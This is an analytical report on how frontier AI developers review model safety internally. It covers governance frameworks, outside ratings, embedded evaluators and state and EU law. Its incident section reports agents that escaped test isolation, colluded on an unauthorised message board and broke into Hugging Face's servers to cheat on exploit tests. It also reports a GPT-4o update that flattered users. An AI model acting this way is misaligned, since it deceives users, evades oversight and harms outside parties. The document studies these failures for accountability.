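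In the same post, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company considered the original, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November 2026. On 28 September it was working on a framework to codify its new practices, and in mid-November Kumari was still using version 2's terms to describe the company's testing.

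In September, OpenAI called for safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues, which adds a review during training that version 2 did not require. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November post, OpenAI now has a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and the company accepts that this will slow its releases. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, adds that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification.

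The Insider also describes the Control Room, a central service that can stop any research job within 35 seconds. The software running a model sends the service a permission request before producing an answer. If the service fails, frontier research models cannot produce any output until it is back.

The next point for review is the move to internal deployment. At that stage, according to IT之家, staff can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before broader internal use.

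How much this helps with combined risks depends on what each safety case covers. If one case covers a whole training run, the people writing it have to state their assumptions about refusals, the network and shared software, and somebody may notice that the assumptions conflict. If each job has its own justification instead, the training job and the evaluation job could both pass, and no justification would cover the software store, because it is not a job. OpenAI's new network controls might help more in that example. They are meant to prevent a break-in at one service from being enough to open a path to the internet, so they could block the path even if no reviewer had spotted the combination.

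### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

All twelve safety frameworks in METR's comparison have provisions on accountability. They differ in who makes the final decision, but nearly always give it to senior people. In an earlier edition that covered three developers, METR found only intentions to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version relies on Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which the company describes what its models can do, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains. A Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. Under the 2025 version, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going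 ahead. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares in the decision, and so has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. But Jared Kaplan, who took on the role in 2024, is also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that review, which is hard to measure, should go to someone without a second job of that kind. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent, but it acts by choosing directors, which is a slow way to influence a launch.

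Anthropic has also moved some of its review earlier. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company raised the safety and security standards it must meet before pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. It now assesses major new algorithms before using them in training, for safety and for how easily people could monitor the result.

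Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "alert thresholds", test results indicating that a model may be close to a dangerous level of ability. When a model reaches a threshold, staff draw up a response plan for approval by one or more internal councils, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If the model reaches the dangerous level, a council must judge the safety case adequate before the model's general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. On paper, Google DeepMind's councils have more authority than OpenAI's committee, which only gives advice.

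Under its 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft first tests a model early for signs of high-risk abilities and examines it more deeply if it finds any. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then receive a recommendation on release. The recommendation must show that the remaining risk is medium or lower and that the model's benefits outweigh that risk. This comes close to the cost condition, but the executives weighing risks against benefits may count only the harm Microsoft itself would bear.

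In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would help somebody bring one about. Research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines where needed, and a leadership team decides. Meta undertakes not to release a High-risk model and to stop developing a Critical one. (The companies revise these documents often, so details from the 2025 versions may have changed.)

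| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A release, major change or powerful internal agent that might reach a threshold | Regular Risk Reports; a markedly more capable model | An alert threshold in testing | Early signs of high-risk abilities | A frontier model that might enable a listed catastrophe |
| Who prepares the evidence | Testing and safeguards staff | Technical staff | Model and safety teams | Development and testing teams | Research and product teams |
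| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and outside experts | Internal specialists | Staff who write the recommendation | Reviewers from several disciplines |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils | Executives for AI governance or their delegates | A leadership team |
| Who can override | Leadership can reject advice; the board can reverse leadership | The board, whose majority the Trust can choose | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
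| Is internal deployment covered? | Partly, and more since August 2026 | Partly, through Risk Reports | Large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research | Development pauses if a risk cannot be mitigated | Access restricted for High and Critical models |

Where the table lists "nobody named", the board of directors still has its ordinary power over executives. No outsider has a veto at any of the five companies. Google DeepMind's councils may differ less from OpenAI's advisory group than the documents' wording suggests, because the senior managers who approve a plan in committee may be the ones who wanted it.

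### When a competitor takes less care

Theory predicts that a developer will find review harder to sustain when its rivals skip theirs. Several companies account for this in their frameworks with clauses that let them do less if others do less.

OpenAI's clause on what it calls marginal risk lets it lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The company reasons that the rival's release would already have made the world more dangerous, so strict safeguards at OpenAI would achieve less.

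In its ordinary reviews, OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The conditions in the marginal-risk clause do not apply to that judgment, so a rival's carelessness could affect a recommendation without any announcement.

The reasoning is sound for some dangers. Suppose a rival's model would help 80 percent of the people who try to misuse it, and OpenAI's would help 5 percent with strong safeguards or 40 percent with weaker ones. If OpenAI's were the only model, weakening its safeguards would raise the share of misusers it helps by 35 percentage points. If misusers can try both models, and success with one is independent of success with the other, the share who get help rises by only 7 points, from 81 to 88 percent, because most of them would get help from the rival's model anyway.

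It works badly for loss of control. To use invented figures, suppose the rival's model has a 10 percent chance of escaping human control in a year, and OpenAI's has a 1 percent chance with strong safeguards or 8 percent with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards raises the chance of at least one escape from about 11 to 17 percent, nearly as much as if the rival did not exist. One company's failure does not remove the danger of another's. If OpenAI applied its condition on overall risk honestly, it would seldom relax safeguards against misaligned models. The advisory group would make a recommendation, and the chief executive, who also has to worry about the rival's sales, would decide.

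Anthropic's change was broader. It had promised to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, although it could lower those safeguards if a rival had already passed the same threshold without equivalent measures. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

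A promise to stop alone may well achieve little if three rivals carry on. But the company itself judges whether it is far enough ahead to stop, and it would benefit from continuing. It may also rarely be far enough ahead. Mathur cites the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that only a few months often separate the leading American developers. Chris Painter of METR also objected at the time that, without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic did choose to delay its next model in November 2026. A company can be cautious without a binding promise, but its staff then have no rule to cite when it isn't cautious.

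Two other companies make their safeguards depend on competitors in less obvious ways. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 edition of its framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's Critical level applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model can fall below that level without becoming less capable if a rival's product already enables the same catastrophe. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology and chemistry by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

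The companies say they would prefer common rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal in which OpenAI argues that shared standards would let developers take more precautions without falling behind competitors. OpenAI says it bore the cost of its own pause in training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Amodei wants legislation that would require developers to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block them. Both proposals fit the earlier two-company example, in which each developer skips review unless a rule binds them both. However, OpenAI's proposal leaves open how the standards would be enforced, and a voluntary standard would not remove the incentive to skip review.

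### What the documents leave out

The frameworks cover catastrophic harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a far lower threshold, but many harms still fall below it. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers lesser harms, but neither framework specifies who reviews a decision that might cause them, or whether anyone can stop it.

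Even a catastrophic risk can fall outside the main process if nobody can measure it well. OpenAI sets a capability threshold for a risk only if it can build or adopt tests that closely track that risk. It puts several other risks in a research group, including models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that undermine their own safeguards. These risks can still affect how OpenAI reviews a model. For example, if a model has High capability in a tracked category, its safeguards must withstand any tendency to undermine them that testers have found. But OpenAI has not set a High level for undermining safeguards.

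A risk can move between documents, as persuasion did at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company removed it from the Preparedness Framework and said it would rely on usage rules and misuse investigations. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The company therefore relies mainly on remediation for this risk. That may be sensible for a propaganda campaign, which investigators can find and shut down, but it is less convincing for an election, because people may vote before investigators find the campaign.

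The documents also cannot show whether anyone followed them. OpenAI promises to record the reports that reach the advisory group and the group's reasoning, but it keeps those records inside the company. In November 2026 it agreed to admit embedded assessors from four organisations. These are outside evaluators who have working access for a set period. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI described their first assessments as complementing its safety cases and focusing on models in training and in internal use. The assessors might therefore test whether the claims in a safety case are true.

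Finding out how the company reached a decision would be harder. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. According to thezvi, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If a member of the advisory group raised a concern and then dropped it under pressure, the evidence would most likely be in those messages and conversations.

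## How outsiders rate internal review, and what the law requires

Outsiders can grade what a company publishes even if they cannot read its internal messages. The grades so far are low, and they depend heavily on how much a company promises and how clearly it writes.

### Scoring the published frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal, co-written by three of them, that adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

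A company scores 0 percent on a criterion if its framework never mentions it, 50 if the framework covers it moderately but with important gaps, and 100 if the coverage is exemplary. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent. The median was 18.

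| Score (percent) | Overall | Governance | Board risk oversight | Internal audit | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 10 or less | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 10 or less | 10 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 10 or less | 50 | 25 |
| Median of all twelve | 18 | 20 | 10 or less | 0 | 0 |

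Only OpenAI, Anthropic and the South Korean company Naver scored above 10 percent on board oversight. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, because it stated that its framework is subject to the company's ordinary internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors would examine the AI risks or only check that staff had followed the procedure.

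A company can score highly for describing an arrangement even if the arrangement is weak. OpenAI earned 90 percent for its board committee, although its framework does not require the chief executive to tell that committee about an override. It earned another 90 percent for having the Safety Advisory Group. The group cannot delay a decision, but this counted against OpenAI only under a separate criterion, on whether anyone can challenge management. OpenAI scored 50 percent on that criterion, which was the joint highest mark.

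Low scores are also hard to interpret, because they may reflect what a company publishes rather than what it does. Google DeepMind did badly on governance partly because the assessed text mentioned only "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Naming its safety councils would presumably have raised the score without changing anything the councils do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes, or less. As an example of doing less, they cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the document on test results that its framework had promised.

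The ranking also depends on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by a single point, and it owes that lead to governance, where it is 14 points ahead. An average of the other three headings gives OpenAI 33 percent and Anthropic 29, so OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about a fifth of the total. And the scores are ageing. They cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which still contained the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. (SaferAI, where the researchers worked, also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They disclose this.)

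The most useful result may be the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision found among the twelve on each criterion. For governance the ceiling is 75 percent, against a median of 20. For risk analysis it is only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the industry may not yet know how to analyse these risks well, whereas board committees, risk officers and auditors have existed in banking and aviation for decades and most AI developers have not adopted them. That seems right about governance, but companies outside the leading five developers set the highest mark on 16 of the 65 criteria, and strict review of dangerous models is easier to promise for a company that is unlikely to build one soon.

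### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Up to 3 June 2026, it collected public documents, test results, news of incidents and companies' survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the other five a D- or an F.

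Under "governance and accountability", Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Three of the four indicators in that area concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate, so these are not grades on internal review. The index places risk management under "safety frameworks", where the same companies received a B-, C+, C and C-. A developer could therefore improve its governance grade by publishing a good whistleblowing policy without changing its release process.

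The experts chose their own weights within each area, and the institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. An average of C could therefore come from seven similar grades or from a mix of high and low ones. Ratings also depend on which evidence they count. Meta scores one point above Google DeepMind in the SaferAI scores but clearly below it in the index. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit commitments, since other ratings also reward safety research and published test results.

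The written recommendations are more informative than the letter grades. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. It advises Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits, and adds that it is unclear which of the company's internal bodies could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.

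The advice on overrides addresses a real weakness, but a veto alone would not make OpenAI's advisers independent, because the chief executive would still appoint them. OpenAI could make a smaller change that might do more good by requiring the chief executive to report any override to the board's committee before the launch, while the board can still reverse the decision.

### The case for internal audit

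Internal audit is the clearest gap in both assessments. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, also by Schuett, argues that this gap is an obvious one to fill. Dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone noticing, and some harms are hard to prevent once a model is in use, so a board needs to know whether the company's risk controls work. Executives are poorly placed to tell the board because they would be reporting on themselves. Auditors could find controls that exist only on paper, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and give whistleblowers someone to approach outside the management chain.

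In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues divided the design of an audit function into four practical choices: what it examines, who staffs it, how often it carries out audits and what it may access.

Auditors could examine the tests run on a model, the systems around the model, or the way the company makes decisions. In the earlier invented example, auditors examining the model tests would have found nothing wrong, because the evaluation team was following good practice. Auditors examining decision-making could have noticed, even without understanding reinforcement learning, that nobody compared the changes that different teams approved in the same week.

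An AI developer can staff its internal audits with its own employees, an outside firm, or both. Employees learn how the company works, but they may hope to be promoted into the teams they audit. An outside firm is less vulnerable to pressure from product managers, though it may want its contract renewed. It also has to learn the technology from employees who may be reluctant to spend time explaining it. A mixed team seems the best fit, with permanent staff who know the organisation and specialists who join for particular audits.

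How often auditors check a control determines how long it can stay broken unnoticed. If a control can fail at any time and auditors check it once a year, it will have been broken for six months on average when they find out. With quarterly checks, the average falls to six weeks. A developer may release several models in six months, so an annual audit would often reach the board too late to affect any of them. Auditors could instead check some controls continuously, or start an audit whenever the company adopts a new training method or has a serious incident.

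Even frequent audits cover only a sample of decisions. Suppose a company makes 200 review decisions in a year and auditors examine 20 of them at random. If staff skipped a required step in five of the 200, the auditors have about a 41 percent chance of seeing at least one of those cases. If staff skipped it in 30, the chance is about 97 percent. Audits are therefore good at finding frequent lapses but likely to miss a single bad decision that causes a disaster.

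To be useful, auditors would need to see training methods, security weaknesses and disputes between executives and reviewers. Every additional person who can see such material might leak it or have an account stolen. A developer can reduce this risk by letting auditors read the most sensitive files only on its own machines. Unlike outside assessors, internal auditors report to the board, so nobody has to censor their findings to protect trade secrets, but the public never sees those findings.

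Schuett partly concedes the usual objections to internal audit, which concern speed, expertise and independence. Audits add friction, executives can capture the auditors, and the benefit depends on whether the auditors can recognise a practice that does not work. The objection about speed is probably the weakest, because auditors do not approve launches and mainly slow staff down by asking them questions. Limited expertise is a more serious problem when auditors try to judge whether a test measures what it should. It matters less when they check whether the person who approved a release had received the test results first. To protect the auditors' independence, the board rather than the chief executive can appoint the head of audit, set that person's pay and control the budget. This works only if the board wants to hear bad news. Schuett argues more broadly that audit may well be insufficient,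 but that developers should not skip a practice that other industries already consider basic.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, a more unusual step than internal audit. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September.

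The table compares those four arrangements with the one that METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
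| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its own monitors missed | Versions of the model and records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that follow training | Six weeks; selected models, test results and safety-case documents | Nothing about models used only inside the company |
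| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, with few details given | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public |

Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This is a good way to test a safety case because evidence can disprove a specific claim. If Apollo finds one model that tried to subvert its developers during internal use, the third claim is false, however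 well OpenAI argues the rest.

METR can choose its own priorities, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Goodfire's work looks least like an independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work.

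None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. This is the most important gap for internal safety review. The assessors may discover that a model is misaligned or that a test is poor, but nobody has asked them to find out whether executives overrode the Safety Advisory Group. The closest planned work is a second Transluce assessment in early 2027, which will last about eight weeks and is meant to include information on how test results influence release decisions.

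Critics mostly compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and have limited freedom to speak to staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams, and withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

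OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the company was giving access to the tools and models most relevant to specific safety claims.

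This argument has some merit, since a team with a precise question and the right data may learn more in four months than one that looks around the building without a set question. The November terms are also far more generous than the earlier ones. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were less reliable than human researchers. But a company that chooses the questions can avoid the ones it doesn't want answered, even if it grants every request for data. The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised.

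### What Anthropic has done on its pledge

Anthropic moved earlier than OpenAI and has gone further. *Anthropic's Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) describes evaluators who would follow the decisions behind a model, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. The last task is missing at OpenAI. The company also announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards.

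A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to the Argentine news site Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the company designs its models. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can require redactions within narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

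This is a notable change from the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference, and all twelve scored zero on that criterion. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

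Only METR has the good terms, because it alone has reached the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic says evaluators should be financially independent of the companies they examine, but Accenture is a large commercial partner, so it will be harder to persuade people of its independence than of METR's.

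Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but bank examiners have more independence and power. A bank does not choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see, and the regulator that sends them can order it to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

Two METR publications from 5 November give an early idea of what such access can achieve. They come from a separate project that began before the September pledge, but Anthropic shared private data and let METR interview its researchers. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July had been low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating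 AI research.

This is rare evidence about the quality of an internal judgment, because METR could see much of what Anthropic's own reviewers had seen. It supports Anthropic's conclusion about the danger but casts some doubt on how the company applied its threshold. "Plausible" is a modest claim, and one case is weak evidence about other reviews. METR published almost four months after 15 July, so its doubts could help Anthropic improve its next assessment but came too late to affect how the company used those models over the summer.

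The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, although they could state their main conclusions about risk freely. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what had sped up the company's research would help others go faster and so increase the risk.

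He may be right about that particular evidence. Even so, the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but Anthropic chooses the evaluator for now, and that choice becomes very important.

### What the law asks of internal governance

The European Union has the most specific rules on who should do what inside a developer. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning severe, large-scale ones. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce those requirements with fines from 2 August 2026.

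Commitment 8 of the code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to define responsibilities for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation, give the people responsible enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. The code lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and providing assurance that the whole process is adequate. These closely follow the three lines model, with a board on top.

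The code then sets out one division of labour that it presumes to be sufficient. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, provides oversight. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance, with the help of an internal audit function or its equivalent.

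Few of the arrangements described so far would fit this model neatly. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could not serve as the separate monitoring executive while also being chief science officer. These companies may still be complying, because a signatory can satisfy the commitment in another way and may have auditors or risk officers that its published framework leaves out. But it would have to explain to European regulators why its arrangement is adequate, which no rating organisation can require.

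California relies on publication instead. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The main duties apply to frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, which must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the developer institutes "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

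The statute does not specify those practices. It requires no risk officer, board committee or internal audit, and a developer can reduce what it must comply with by promising less. Two other provisions are stricter. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had complained that companies sometimes weakened their commitments without explanation, and this should make that harder. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. At OpenAI, this could alert the board to an override if an employee was willing to report it.

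The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. An unnecessary delay cost $2 million in the earlier calculation, which used invented figures. A company that compared only those two numbers would skip the review and pay the fine. But a lawsuit can cost a company much more than the fine, through legal fees and what the company has to disclose.

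New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, so it too relies on developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days. Faster reporting helps the state respond to failures that have already happened, so the shorter deadline strengthens remediation more than preventive review. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

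The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to prescribing a structure. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The rating organisations found the auditor and the committee missing at most developers, so the accord could change internal review more than California's statute does if the companies carry it out. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI already counts its November assessments towards the accord, even though none of them examines whether the company follows its own review process.

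## Incidents that internal review did not prevent

AI developers tend to explain their internal decisions most fully after something goes wrong. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, a chatbot flattered its users, AI agents broke into another company, and cybersecurity tests unintentionally reached three outside organisations. The same questions apply to each case: whose decisions together led to the failure, what review took place, what warnings existed, who noticed the failure and when, and what the company fixed.

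### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and some of them were asking it for deeply personal advice.

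According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff often test minor changes to a model separately, then merge them and evaluate the merged model for launch. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic combined changes to the model's use of feedback, its memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

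OpenAI did review the combination. It ran automated tests on the merged model, had experienced staff talk to it at length, checked its safety and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like it. But no launch test measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Cross-cutting review can therefore fail if nobody measures what the combination changes.

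Some of the expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Other staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not yet part of launch decisions. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good quantitative results and launched, which it later called "the wrong call". By the company's account, the testers had voiced a doubt without recommending a delay, so the decision did not quite override them.

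The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early signs, including users' feedback, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the user trials look good. This gives testers more power to stop a launch, but it could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

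An earlier review could probably have found the sycophancy using what OpenAI already knew. The company's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the problem, and it began adding tests for it within a week of the rollback. OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers, though it describes the choice as one between launching the update and withholding it.

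### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately in sealed environments, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on their tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

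Several ordinary choices contributed to this. Evaluators had switched off the safeguards that customers' models have so that they could measure the models' full ability. Researchers had trained the main model, which OpenAI never meant to release, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Infrastructure staff had given the supposedly isolated agents a shared service for fetching software, with a shared login. The 898 test tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, many of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

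Each choice made the others more dangerous. An agent that gives up easily would have abandoned an impossible task, and without a shared service, agents could not have cheated together. The safeguards also mattered. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software ChatGPT uses could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI lists "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks" among the common causes of security gaps.

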